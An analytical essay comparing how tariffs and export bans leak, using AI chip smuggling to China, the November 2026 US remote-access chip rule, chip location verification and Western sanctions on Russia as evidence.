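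A uniform tariff can also hurt an outsider less. In the earlier example, a 25 percent tariff on China alone made an American importer switch from a $100 Chinese fan to a $110 Mexican one. If Mexico is also outside the club and pays the same tariff, its fan costs $137.50 against $125 for the Chinese one, and the Chinese company keeps its customer. A uniform tariff leaks less than one on China alone, but it also keeps outsiders from losing customers to one another because of the tariff. If Mexico joins the club, its fan costs $110 again, so each country that joins increases the sales that the remaining outsiders stand to lose.

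Denying chips to all outsiders would give smugglers more customers. A Malaysian cloud company that could once buy servers legally would now compete with Chinese buyers on the gray market. That would raise prices there, increasing the penalty on China but also the reward for smuggling.

Denying chips to all outsiders would also give more countries a reason to develop their own, or to buy from China once China has enough to sell. Suppose a rival chip costs $20 billion to develop. If Chinese companies buy 2 million and no one else buys any, each chip has to recover $10,000 of that cost. If other denied countries buy another 2 million, that falls to $5,000. The danger is probably years away, since prices in Shenzhen suggest that Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand at home, but a club that expects its penalty to last has to plan for it.

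A true club would let these countries escape the restrictions by joining, an option current US controls do not offer. Singapore could join, adopt the club's export rules and buy freely. As more countries joined, fewer outsiders would have a reason to smuggle, but smugglers would have more places to buy. A front buyer in Singapore, for example, could again order servers without a license.

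## Who has to stop the leak

American customs officers enforce US tariffs, and the US government collects money when they catch an evader. But when a server in Malaysia is about to leave for Shenzhen, the people who can stop it are a data center manager, a freight company or a Malaysian official. None of them works for the US government, and some may profit from letting the server go.

### A customs service and an export control office

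Catching tariff evasion brings in money. In the White House's central estimate, illegal transshipment costs the US Treasury about $25 billion a year, more than the $23 billion annual budget of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). That is probably an overestimate, but even a tenth of it, $2.5 billion, would pay for many inspectors.

In the 526 days after President Trump's second inauguration, CBP found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments that it had already released, up from 93,744 in the previous 526 days. It billed importers $25.8 billion for them, up from $9.6 billion, though importers may dispute these bills or never pay them. The figures cover every kind of discrepancy, and new tariffs lead to honest mistakes as well as fraud. The average bill fell from about $102,000 to $80,000 even though tariffs had risen, so CBP seems to be catching many more small cases.

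Since these goods had already left the port, officers could usually ask only for money. When the punishment is that weak, evasion can be profitable even if detection is likely.

Congress gave BIS, which enforces the chip controls, $191 million for fiscal year 2024, less than 1 percent of CBP's current budget. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because CBP also patrols the land borders and screens travelers. But BIS has to check what happens to goods all over the world, and it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia when CNAS studied the problem in 2025. BIS can fine violators, but the US government collects no revenue when a server stays in Malaysia instead of being smuggled onward.

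Private companies also help enforce tariffs. Under the Enforce and Protect Act, an American manufacturer can ask CBP to investigate an importer that it suspects of evading antidumping duties. The manufacturer has a good reason to look for fraud, because the evader is taking its customers. The companies closest to chip smuggling make and sell the servers, and they profit from a sale whether or not the buyer is honest. They risk prosecution and damage to their reputations, but they don't lose customers to the smugglers.

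### What the November 2026 rule asks of sellers and data centers

The US government has now given sellers and data center operators much more of the work of stopping leaks. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while the agency collects comments. BIS has to enforce the rule but was apparently not its main author, since it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

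One part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. The license requirement moves the first government check to before the chips leave, so officials can ask who the buyer is and where it will install the servers while they can still refuse the sale.

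The exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent company saves BIS from reviewing every order by Microsoft or Amazon, and US prosecutors can reach the parent company if something goes wrong. It also gives American companies an advantage over local ones. A Thai technology industry source quoted in The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Thai data centers to face higher costs and slower purchases, and American cloud companies to face the least disruption. The source has a stake in the rules, but the advantage follows directly from the exemption.

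The other main part covers foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) why renting their chips had been lawful. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. The chip stayed where it was, so nothing had been exported.

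BIS requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will exceed the limit on Chinese use, but still doesn't require one for the computing itself. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data center in Johor that bought its chips lawfully for Malaysian customers will need a license if it later rents enough of them to Chinese customers to exceed the limit. Officials will consider applications case by case.

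The operator therefore has to know who its customers are, who owns them, and whether they are renting the computing power to others. Suppose a Thai company rents 1,000 H100s in Bangkok and lets a Chinese company use them. The data center's records show only a Thai customer that pays its bills. To find the Chinese user, the operator would have to trace ownership, study network traffic, or demand information that the customer may not want to give.

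The operator also has to add up the chips its Chinese customers use, because the limit of roughly 760 H100s applies to the whole data center. Two customers with 400 each would exceed it. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten data centers, 7,000 in total, without any site exceeding the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads. That should cover a company that connects the ten sites to train one large model, but it might not cover one that runs a separate copy of a finished model at each site.

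One exemption will be particularly hard to police. Chinese companies can still use foreign data centers for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows to each user. BIS considers these harmless to national security. But a customer can use the same chips to train a language model at other times, so the operator or an inspector would need to know what software the customer is running.

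### A tariff threat behind the chip ban

The rule also contains a warning to governments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider measures against them. It could deny American goods to a country or its companies by requiring more chip licenses, lowering the country's status under US export controls, or restricting sales to particular foreign companies. It could also penalize the country's own exports through import restrictions.

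The United States is therefore threatening trade penalties to stop chips from reaching buyers it has denied them to. American officers can't search a warehouse in Malaysia, but they can tax or stop Malaysian goods when they arrive in Los Angeles. For the five countries that already need licenses to buy chips, a threat against their exports is also stronger than a threat of more license requirements.

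Suppose a transit country sells the United States $50 billion of goods a year. A 5 percent tariff would cost it $2.5 billion if its exporters bore the whole amount. At November's prices in Shenzhen, middlemen who moved 1,000 B300 servers through the country would make about $2.25 billion after the costs assumed earlier. The two sums are similar, but the government would lose far more from the tariff than it gained from the smuggling, because most of the middlemen's profit would go to a few private companies, some of them foreign.

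Carrying out the threat might even benefit the United States if Nordhaus is right about modest tariffs, but the experience of 2018 and 2019 suggests that American buyers would pay most of the cost.

The administration has already used tariffs to press other governments to enforce trade bans. In July 2026, it put a 12.5 percent tariff on about a third of Singapore's domestic exports to the United States (Subhani 2026, *US flags 40 economies, including S’pore, in China’s ‘shadow transshipment network’*). The administration alleged that Singapore and dozens of other economies had failed to ban goods made with forced labor or to enforce such bans effectively. This tariff makes the threat over chips more believable, even after the Supreme Court ruled against most of the earlier tariffs.

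Much depends on what the United States counts as tolerating evasion, because a government may be trying to stop smugglers and failing. If officials in Washington judge it by the number of cases that come to light, it has a reason not to look for more. Singapore's prosecutions have produced some of the best public evidence about the chip trade. A government that expected such evidence to bring a tariff on all its exporters might warn smugglers privately rather than prosecute them.

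The trade penalty could leak too. If Malaysian goods faced a high tariff because of smuggled chips, exporters could label them Vietnamese, and customs officers would have to check for disguised Malaysian products as well as Chinese ones. The tariff threat also doesn't address chips that smugglers send to China directly from the United States, which may be the largest source.

### How to track a chip after it leaves

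Chips are easier to track than chairs, because only a few companies make them and each chip has a serial number. A manufacturer could keep a register of which chip went to which building and send inspectors to check that the chips are still there.

Inspectors who read only the labels can be fooled, as the allegations about dummy servers in the Super Micro case show. Inspectors could do better by turning the servers on and reading the chips' identities electronically, which a non-working dummy can't imitate. They would also do better to arrive unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can borrow servers from another site or bring back the missing ones for the day.

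Location verification would let inspectors check a chip without visiting it. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random message over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret digital key and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ vT / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, T is the time between sending the message and receiving the answer, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If a computer in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio link, where signals travel about 300 kilometers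 per millisecond, would take more than 17 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. A relay in Malaysia that passes the message to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't help, since the message still has to go to Shenzhen and back. There are other ways to defeat the check, though:

| What has happened | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| A smuggled server in Shenzhen is connected to the internet | The answer takes too long to have come from Malaysia |
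| A smuggled server in Shenzhen is kept offline | No answer |
| Someone has copied the chip's secret key to a device in Malaysia | Nothing wrong |
| A Chinese company rents the chip in Malaysia | Nothing wrong |

If a chip doesn't answer, the manufacturer still learns which buyer to question, though the server may only be offline for repairs. A smuggled chip also keeps working unless its designers made it depend on regular checks. The key should be difficult to copy if the chip stores it well. Network congestion may delay the reply from a chip that really is in Malaysia to 30 milliseconds, so one slow reply proves little, and officials would need several tries or more computers nearby. Distinguishing a chip in Hanoi from one just across the Chinese border would take very precise timing.

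The last row of the table lists the most serious limitation, because renting may supply Chinese companies with more computing power than smuggling does. Location verification would help enforce the licenses for Malaysia and the other four countries, but it wouldn't help a data center operator find out who its customers are.

US officials have already put simpler tracking devices in shipments of AI chips to catch diversions to China, according to unnamed sources in a 2025 report whose headline appears in The Nation. A hidden tracker can reveal a route that investigators didn't know about, but a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind.

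### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. It was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and supporters are trying to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved its own version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

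The current draft could produce a weaker law than the bill's name suggests. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Commerce Department could choose among inspections, location signals and statements from companies about where their chips are. If it chose company statements alone, the law would add little beyond another false statement for prosecutors to charge, because front buyers already lie to manufacturers.

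In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) identifies two more weaknesses in the committee's text. It mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or unannounced, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are clear from the passages quoted. If the bill became law this December, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. It would then cover chips that companies export or move between owners abroad, but people holding smuggled chips are unlikely to add a tracking system to them.

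The chip industry questions whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions.

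Physics supports Foster's view, at least for the basic check, and chips that can sign messages are ordinary technology. It is more difficult to make the check stay hard to defeat for years when owners have physical access to the chip, so the two statements may be about different standards. A seller also has a reason to resist tracking, since customers might prefer a rival's chip that doesn't report its location.

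### Stronger penalties for false origin

Customs officers need a penalty that makes lying about a chair's origin unprofitable, but they don't need to follow the chair after it enters the United States. In August 2025, the US announced an additional 40 percent tariff on goods that officials found to have been illegally transshipped, whatever country they came from. It was separate from the 40 percent rate in the proposed trade deal with Vietnam.

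Such a rate would have deterred evasion much better than just collecting the unpaid tariff. Suppose an importer passes off $100 worth of Chinese goods, subject to a 50 percent tariff, as Vietnamese, pays 12.5 percent instead, and spends $5 on the detour. If the goods sell for $150, the importer makes $32.50 when nobody notices. An importer who gets caught and only has to pay the missing tariff loses $5, so evasion is profitable on average until the chance of detection reaches 87 percent. Adding another 40 percent raises the loss to $45 and lowers the threshold to 42 percent.

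The rate is probably no longer in force. President Trump set it under the same emergency powers as the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. When Subhani described the rate that August, the White House had just published its list of countries at risk of being used for evasion but had announced no immediate action against them. Officials can still demand unpaid duties and impose penalties under ordinary customs law.

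That list includes all five countries covered by the November chip rule. The White House divides the list into three tiers. The first includes Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Of the five chip rule countries, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are in the second tier, for countries with large flows and close ties to Chinese supply chains, and Singapore is in the third, for smaller economies. The list covers so many of America's trading partners that it gives customs officers little help in choosing which containers to open.

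The White House warns that its data do not show how much of the trade was illegal. Even so, Arnold & Porter expects companies that have lawfully moved production out of China to face more questions, because officials are using changes in trade flows to decide whom to investigate. For those companies, stricter enforcement means keeping records of their machines, materials and production, even if they never pay a higher tariff.

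The administration has also tried to make importers easier to punish. An executive order of June 3, 2026, directs officials to raise penalties, restrict foreign companies from acting as importers, and strengthen the rules on disclosure and bonds, according to International Trade Insights (2026). A bond guarantees that somebody will pay the duty if the importer doesn't. These measures address a simple fraud in which a shell company with no property in the United States imports goods under a false label and disappears before the bill arrives. CBP had not put several of them into effect when the White House published its list in August.

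Officials also plan an AI system called the "Detective Border", which is supposed to compare shipping routes, ownership, factory capacity and X-ray images to find goods whose papers look wrong. If a Vietnamese factory has enough machines to make 10,000 chairs a month but exports 50,000, officials should ask where the other 40,000 came from. An X-ray can show whether a container holds chairs, but not which country they came from.

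The system may be better at finding suspects than at proving cases. *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026) reports that US authorities have long focused their limited resources on the cases with the largest possible payouts. Such cases often take years to build, and the goods keep arriving in the meantime. A longer list of suspicious shipments won't speed up enforcement unless there are enough people to investigate them.

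Vietnam's records could help. The United States and Vietnam concluded a customs data agreement in June 2026. If it lets American officers see which Chinese products enter Vietnam and which companies receive them, those officers could make the kind of comparison that Iyoha and colleagues made years after the goods had shipped. They would still need Vietnamese inspectors to visit the factory to check whether it makes chairs.

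### What transit countries stand to gain or lose

Countries on the route do profit from transshipment through port charges, warehouse rents, assembly fees and taxes, as the White House argues, but relabeling brings in much less than real production. If Vietnam kept $2 of every $100 in relabeled goods, it earned only $150 million from the $7.5 billion worth of rerouted goods that Iyoha and colleagues found for 2021. One extra percentage point of tariff on all its exports to the United States, which were about $100 billion that year, would have cost $1 billion, though American buyers would have paid part of it.

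Vietnam therefore has good reason to stop relabeling if it believes the United States will otherwise punish all its exporters. In 2025, its trade ministry ordered stricter origin checks and took over the issuing of many certificates of origin from the national chamber of commerce. The government has much less reason to discourage factories that turn Chinese parts into new products, since they employ Vietnamese workers. An American demand to treat all "China-linked" goods as fraudulent would threaten the growth Vietnam is trying to protect.

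Malaysia has also acted against chip diversion. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for one, but the requirement gives Malaysian officials a domestic law to enforce, which they had lacked.

The United States still imposed its own license requirement on Malaysia 16 months later. That was a sensible precaution if the permit rule had failed, but from Malaysia's side, cooperation did not prevent the penalty. The Malaysian government might still cooperate in the hope of getting licenses approved or avoiding import restrictions, and it is now investigating what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

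Singapore has even more reason to doubt that cooperation brings rewards. It is prosecuting alleged server fraud, and its customs agency says traders may not relabel goods passing through its port as Singaporean. It still appears on both American lists and pays the new 12.5 percent tariff. But it has its own reasons to prosecute, because its economy depends on foreign companies trusting the businesses based there. The charges concern lies told to manufacturers, so Singapore can enforce its own fraud laws without enforcing another country's export controls.

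The Gulf states have a stronger reason to prevent leaks, because they want to keep receiving chips under license. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. Both companies want many more. If the United States discovered that one of them had diverted chips, it could refuse that company's next order.

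How well this works depends on what the lawful business is worth. A Gulf company might expect to earn $800 million from future licensed servers. At November's prices, it would make a profit of about $225 million by diverting 100 servers to China. If the only penalty for getting caught is losing future licenses, the company should stay honest as long as it thinks the chance of detection is above 28 percent. At April 2026 prices, the same diversion would have earned $25 million or less, and a 3 percent chance of detection would have been enough to deter it.

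A small front company in Malaysia has no future business to protect, since it can take one order, send the servers to China and close. The threat of losing lawful supply therefore works best on large, established buyers, and on governments that can make smaller buyers obey.

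## The arguments over which penalty leaks more

Economists disagree about whether taxes or quantity limits are easier to evade. Bhagwati (1978), in *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control*, studied developing countries that restricted imports with tariffs and licenses, and expected more smuggling under licenses. Smugglers can profit from evading either, but a shortage of licenses could easily double the price of an import, whereas tariffs in these countries rarely exceeded 100 percent. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argued that quantity limits can be preferable because officials may find violations more cheaply than unpaid taxes. Becker and colleagues replied that catching and punishing suppliers is still expensive. In their model, a tax can reduce consumption more than a ban does.

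Such rankings can be fragile. *Smuggling and Bhagwati's Nonequivalence Between Tariffs and Quotas* (Larue and Lapan, 2002) showed that replacing a quota with a percentage tariff can leave the importing country worse off, even when smugglers bring in very little.

These works all compare ways of restricting the same good. A club instead chooses between a tariff on what the outsider sells and denial of what it buys. The textbook chapter *Trade Controls* covers both, and warns that tariffs may redirect trade without changing a country's behavior, while export controls leak through third countries if one state acts alone. But nobody appears to have worked out which of the two leaks more. The two main arguments here are therefore reconstructions, in the strongest form the evidence allows.

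### The case that denial leaks more

1. A tariff limits what an evader can gain, but a ban puts no limit on what a smuggler can charge.
2. AI chips pack a lot of value into a small space.
3. The club has to enforce denial in countries where its officers have no authority.
4. A smuggled chip keeps working for years.
5. Therefore more of the penalty escapes under denial, and the damage lasts longer.

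The argument's best premise is that a smuggler's reward has no limit. At late-2026 prices, a smuggler could lose two of every three B300 servers and still break even, which no tariff evader could do. But a high price is also a sign that few servers are getting through. If smugglers could deliver as many as buyers wanted, competition would push the price down to the smugglers' own costs.

In 2025, smugglers were moving an estimated 280,000 chips a year when the price premium was only about 50 percent. A defender of the argument can cite this as evidence that a ban can leak heavily at a fairly modest premium. The premium then rose to several hundred percent, but there is no proof that smuggling rose with it. The size of the premium helps explain why smuggling is hard to stop, but it's a poor guide to how many chips get through.

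A smuggler makes about $2.25 million on one server at November's prices, given the handling costs assumed earlier. An importer who passes off Chinese chairs as Vietnamese makes about $32.50 on each $100 chair, so earning as much would take around 69,000 chairs, or almost 140 containers at 500 chairs per container.

Tariff evaders have to hide only where their goods came from, not the goods themselves, so the small size and high value of AI chips give smugglers less of an advantage over them than it might seem. The main advantage is that fewer people have to know about the shipment.

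Enforcing a tariff on one country's goods also depends on facts abroad that officers can't easily check. But the club can refuse to let a chair in until the importer produces evidence, and it would gain a similar advantage over chips if it denied them to every outsider.

Smuggled chips accumulate because they last for years, but this doesn't raise the share that escapes the ban. Suppose an outsider would buy 100 chips a year if there were no ban, but instead smuggles in 20 a year and uses each for five years. After five years it has 100 smuggled chips. Without the ban it would have had 500, so the share that escaped is still 20 percent.

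Durability changes how quickly the club can repair a leak. If smuggling stopped completely at that point, 80 of the 100 chips would still be running a year later, whereas if customs officers stopped all false labeling, the tariff would apply in full again from the next shipment. Old chips can also gain value when new ones are scarce, as when A100 prices tripled in June 2026.

### The case that tariffs leak more

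1. A tariff on one country covers thousands of products, which a great many companies can make or relabel. Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute, and only a few companies build them into servers.
2. An exporter can escape the tariff lawfully and permanently by moving its factory.
3. A chair's origin depends on a definition, while a chip has a serial number.
4. Therefore tariffs leak more, and much of the leak is beyond the reach of enforcement.

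The number of companies makes rerouting hard for customs officers to police. In Vietnam, new firms accounted for 92 percent of the increase in rerouting within single firms, so a blacklist of known offenders would have missed most of it. The club can watch Nvidia and a handful of server makers much more closely.

However, having many makers also makes a tariff more effective, because an American importer can switch from a Chinese fan to a Mexican one. It makes denial less effective, because China may be able to buy a similar chip from another seller. Buying a substitute is not a leak in either case.

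Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad, which closely parallels moving factories. Renting may have given them more computing power than smuggling did and cost China less than moving a factory does.

The strongest part of the case against tariffs is the reply that the United States could restrict most chip rentals with one rule, while restricting Chinese factories in Vietnam would be harder. A government would have to change which goods count as Vietnamese or tax by ownership, and either would hurt Vietnamese workers and suppliers. The duties on solar panels from Southeast Asia show that it can be done, but US officials had to investigate an industry to impose them.

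The point about serial numbers follows Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning. Under a total ban, a B300 in Shenzhen is evidence that somebody broke the rules, while a chair in Los Angeles labeled "Made in Vietnam" isn't evidence either way. But the club's officers can't search data centers in Shenzhen, and the reseller there has broken no Chinese law. People can also move the labels, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

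Violations are harder to spot under a partial ban than under a full one. Because the United States licensed some H200s for China, an H200 there may be legal, and an inspector would have to check its serial number against the sales records. Those records would still settle the matter, whereas no record can settle whether a chair with a Chinese frame and Vietnamese legs and covers is Vietnamese.

### Whether a small leak can defeat a ban

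Another argument is that a leak of the same size can do more damage to a ban than to a tariff. If traders evade a fifth of the tariff, the club still collects the rest. But even a small leak might defeat a ban meant to stop an outsider from training leading AI models, because the outsider needs only enough chips for a few large clusters. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) similarly concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" US attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI.

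The argument assumes a threshold. Let K be the number of chips that some purpose requires, D the number the outsider can get without leaks, and E the number that leak. The leak defeats the ban only if

D < K ≤ D + E

Smuggling makes the difference only if the outsider has too few chips without it and enough with it. The chips also have to end up in the same place, since 50 companies with 200 chips each do not have a cluster of 10,000.

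A cluster of that size would need 1,250 B300 servers. The gray market makes this expensive:

| Price per server | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| US price, $0.55 million | $0.7 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 50 percent premium, as in mid-2025 | $1.0 billion | $10.3 billion |
| $3 million, as in late November 2026 | $3.8 billion | $37.5 billion |

The figure in the last row is probably too low, because an order for even 1,250 servers would push up the price when resellers say they have none in stock. A buyer would also have to combine eight or nine server listings of the average size CNAS found, assuming they were genuine, and then keep the cluster running without Nvidia's repair service.

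A single large conspiracy doesn't have to collect chips from many dealers. Super Micro servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. If each cost about as much as a B300 server does now, there were more than 900 of them, with around 7,400 chips. The small-leak argument therefore looks convincing for 2025, when large shipments were getting through at a bearable price. At late 2026 prices, most companies can't afford a big cluster of smuggled chips.

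The answer also depends heavily on what the ban is for. A military laboratory that needs 200 chips can probably get them however well the club enforces the ban. But a company that runs finished models for the public needs more chips for every extra customer, so it loses some business for each chip it can't get. A ban meant to limit that company loses its effect roughly in proportion to how much leaks, much as a tariff does.

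A tariff's effect on joining also doesn't always shrink in proportion to the leak. Tariff revenue does fall in proportion, but each outsider either joins or doesn't. Where the tariff is barely high enough to make countries join, as in Nordhaus's club with a carbon price of $50, a small leak could keep some of them out.

### The findings under each measure

The table puts the chip estimates next to those for US tariffs, using the three measures of leakage defined earlier.

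| | Denial of AI chips to China | US tariffs on Chinese goods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the penalized flow that escapes | No comparable figure | Roughly 9–24% in 2025 |
| Share of the outsider's supply that came through leaks | About a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 (range: a fifth to more than half) | No comparable figure |
| Extra cost the outsider still pays | On each smuggled server: 50% in mid-2025, 147% under a September 2026 contract, 445–518% in late-2026 quotes | 42–47%, if exporters bear the whole tariff |

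The estimate of the tariff's extra cost is rough. It assumes that goods pay a 50 percent tariff unless they are rerouted, in which case they pay 12.5 percent plus another 5 percent for the detour. Since American buyers paid most of the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, the true cost to Chinese exporters may be far lower.

The most careful figure on tariffs does not fit in any of the cells, because Iyoha and colleagues measured rerouting as a share of Vietnam's exports to the United States, not as a share of the flow that the US penalized or of China's total sales. In the empty tariff cell, the goods that escape the tariffs must be a very small share of everything Chinese companies sell, because most of their customers are outside the United States.

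The empty chip cell matters more, since it's the one people usually mean when they ask which penalty leaks more. It is possible to work out what would have to be true for denial to have leaked less. The US Commerce Department's $67 billion estimate implies that about 18 percent of penalized goods escaped the tariffs. The median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents. For those to be 18 percent of the flow that the ban was meant to stop, Chinese companies would have had to want

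660,000 / 0.18 ≈ 3.7 million

Denial leaked less than the tariffs did if, without the ban, Chinese companies would have bought more banned chips by the end of 2025 than the equivalent of about 17 percent of the world's AI computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. That is double what China had from all sources. China's economy is big enough for this to be plausible, but nobody knows.

Both leaks are larger if lawful avoidance is counted. Adding about 1 million H100-equivalents of rented chips raises the chip leak to 1.66 million. Chinese parts in Vietnam's exports grew by more than twice as much as rerouting did, and if that ratio held for other countries, the tariff leak would rise from 18 percent to around 60 percent. Which penalty leaks more would still depend on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the export controls, and the break-even point would be 2.8 million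 H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the world's total.

### Sanctions on Russia: denying ordinary goods

Comparing a ban on chips with a tariff on chairs can't show whether a leak comes from the penalty or the product, because the products differ at least as much as the penalties do. Western sanctions on Russia help separate the two, because they denied ordinary goods as well as electronics. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their partners banned many exports to Russia, from aircraft parts and pumps to ski suits. According to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), 35 countries took part, and the goods they banned had made up 36 percent of the value of Russia's imports before the war. That makes the sanctions closer to a club's penalty than the US chip controls are.

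Russia has a customs union with Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, so goods that enter any of them can travel on to Russia with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examines monthly exports from the EU and the UK to these three countries. It compares banned products with other products, before and after the sanctions, using exports to the rest of the world as a baseline. Exports of banned goods to the three countries rose by 20 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

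Many of the goods never reached the three countries. A truck from Germany to Kazakhstan would normally drive through Russia, and the EU at first allowed this, so an exporter or trucker who wanted to get goods into Russia only had to name a destination on the far side of it. Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports that European countries recorded with the imports that the three countries recorded. The two had matched closely for years, but more than $2 billion worth of goods went missing in 2022 and again in 2023, about half of the unusual increase in exports.

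The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in February 2023. Missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat relative to other goods. Rerouting was also less common for products that usually need bank financing, which suggests that wary banks helped enforce the ban.

These routes replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the increase in exports of banned goods to the three countries, including goods lost in transit, equalled around 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a newer version of their paper, puts the share at less than 10 percent overall but more than 50 percent for many individual products.

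Other accounts make the route sound much bigger. Brookings describes an export boom to Central Asia and the Caucasus that is too large for local demand to explain. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Kyrgyz imports of specialized dual-use electronics from the EU grew by more than 800 percent between 2022 and 2025. The smaller and larger accounts can both be right, because a flow can be large for the Kyrgyz Republic and still be minor for Russia. Brookings also calls these exports a rounding error for Germany and Italy.

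### The larger routes through China and Turkey

The results change when researchers include every country that kept trading with Russia. Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records, which list both the country that shipped a good and the country that made it. Direct imports of the banned goods fell by 55 percent relative to other imports, but imports of similar products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by almost 150 percent. Russia's imports of the affected products from all sources fell by 27 percent through 2023, so the other routes made up for about half of the loss.

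Almost all of that increase was rerouting rather than a switch to Chinese or Turkish products. About two-thirds of it was goods made in the countries that had banned their export to Russia. On these figures, about a third of the lost imports came back as banned goods.

Estimates differ for goods with military uses. Funke and Wende (2025) found that extra imports from countries without sanctions offset nearly 70 percent of the decline in 50 high-priority products, compared with about 45 percent in broader categories. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that other suppliers had fully replaced two-thirds of strategic products but only a third of all sanctioned products. Yet Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that total imports of the same 50 high-priority products fell by more than half in value for an extended period, which is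 hard to reconcile with a 70 percent offset. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so most researchers rely on what its trading partners report, and some partners have reasons to report less than they ship.

Risinger and Hilgenstock's breakdown shows that the route to Russia depends on the product. Chinese companies took over almost the whole market for static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, but they could not do the same for processors and other integrated circuits. Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers of those, which suggests that Russia was still getting Western-designed chips by a longer route. China has not been able to replace Nvidia's AI chips either.

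### What Russia paid

Korhonen and Simola (2025) found in *From sanctions to price surges* that Russian buyers paid more for sanctioned goods, often drastically more, even when the supplier was in a country with no sanctions. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold to other countries, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026).

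Ball bearings show why trade values can mislead. Fortune (2025) reports that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent from 2021 to 2024. The quantity fell by 13 percent, so each bearing cost about twice as much. Anyone who looked only at the value would think China had more than filled the gap.

The newest estimates of Russia's premium depend on which price it is compared with. In 2025, Russia paid China about 300 percent more for high-priority goods than China's other customers did, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. But for most of the war, Russia paid its suppliers as a whole less than 50 percent above the world price. Both figures can be true if Chinese goods are usually cheaper than the world average. Suppose China sells a part to other customers for $10, the world average is $30, and Russia pays $40. Russia then pays 300 percent more than China's other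 customers but 33 percent more than the world average. Some of the premium may not be a penalty, because Russia was already paying China more before the war, perhaps for better models.

The smaller number is the better measure of what denial cost Russia, because a buyer who paid $40 for a Chinese part would often otherwise have paid $30 for a European one. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues used trademarks to compare more similar goods. Prices of goods under Western brands rose by up to 35 percentage points more than those of similar goods under brands from neutral countries. Russian buyers could often avoid that markup by switching brands, which made up for 23 to 40 percent of the fall in imports under Western brands.

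### Denial without the chips

Denial leaks substantially even when the product is neither tiny nor extremely valuable, so the nature of chips can't be the only reason the chip ban leaks. But the Russian evidence doesn't show that a ban on ordinary goods leaks much more than a tariff on them. Rerouting restored about a third of the lost imports. The share is closer to 18 percent of everything Russia had been buying in the banned categories, including sales that exemptions still allowed. That is within the 9 to 24 percent range for US tariffs on Chinese goods.

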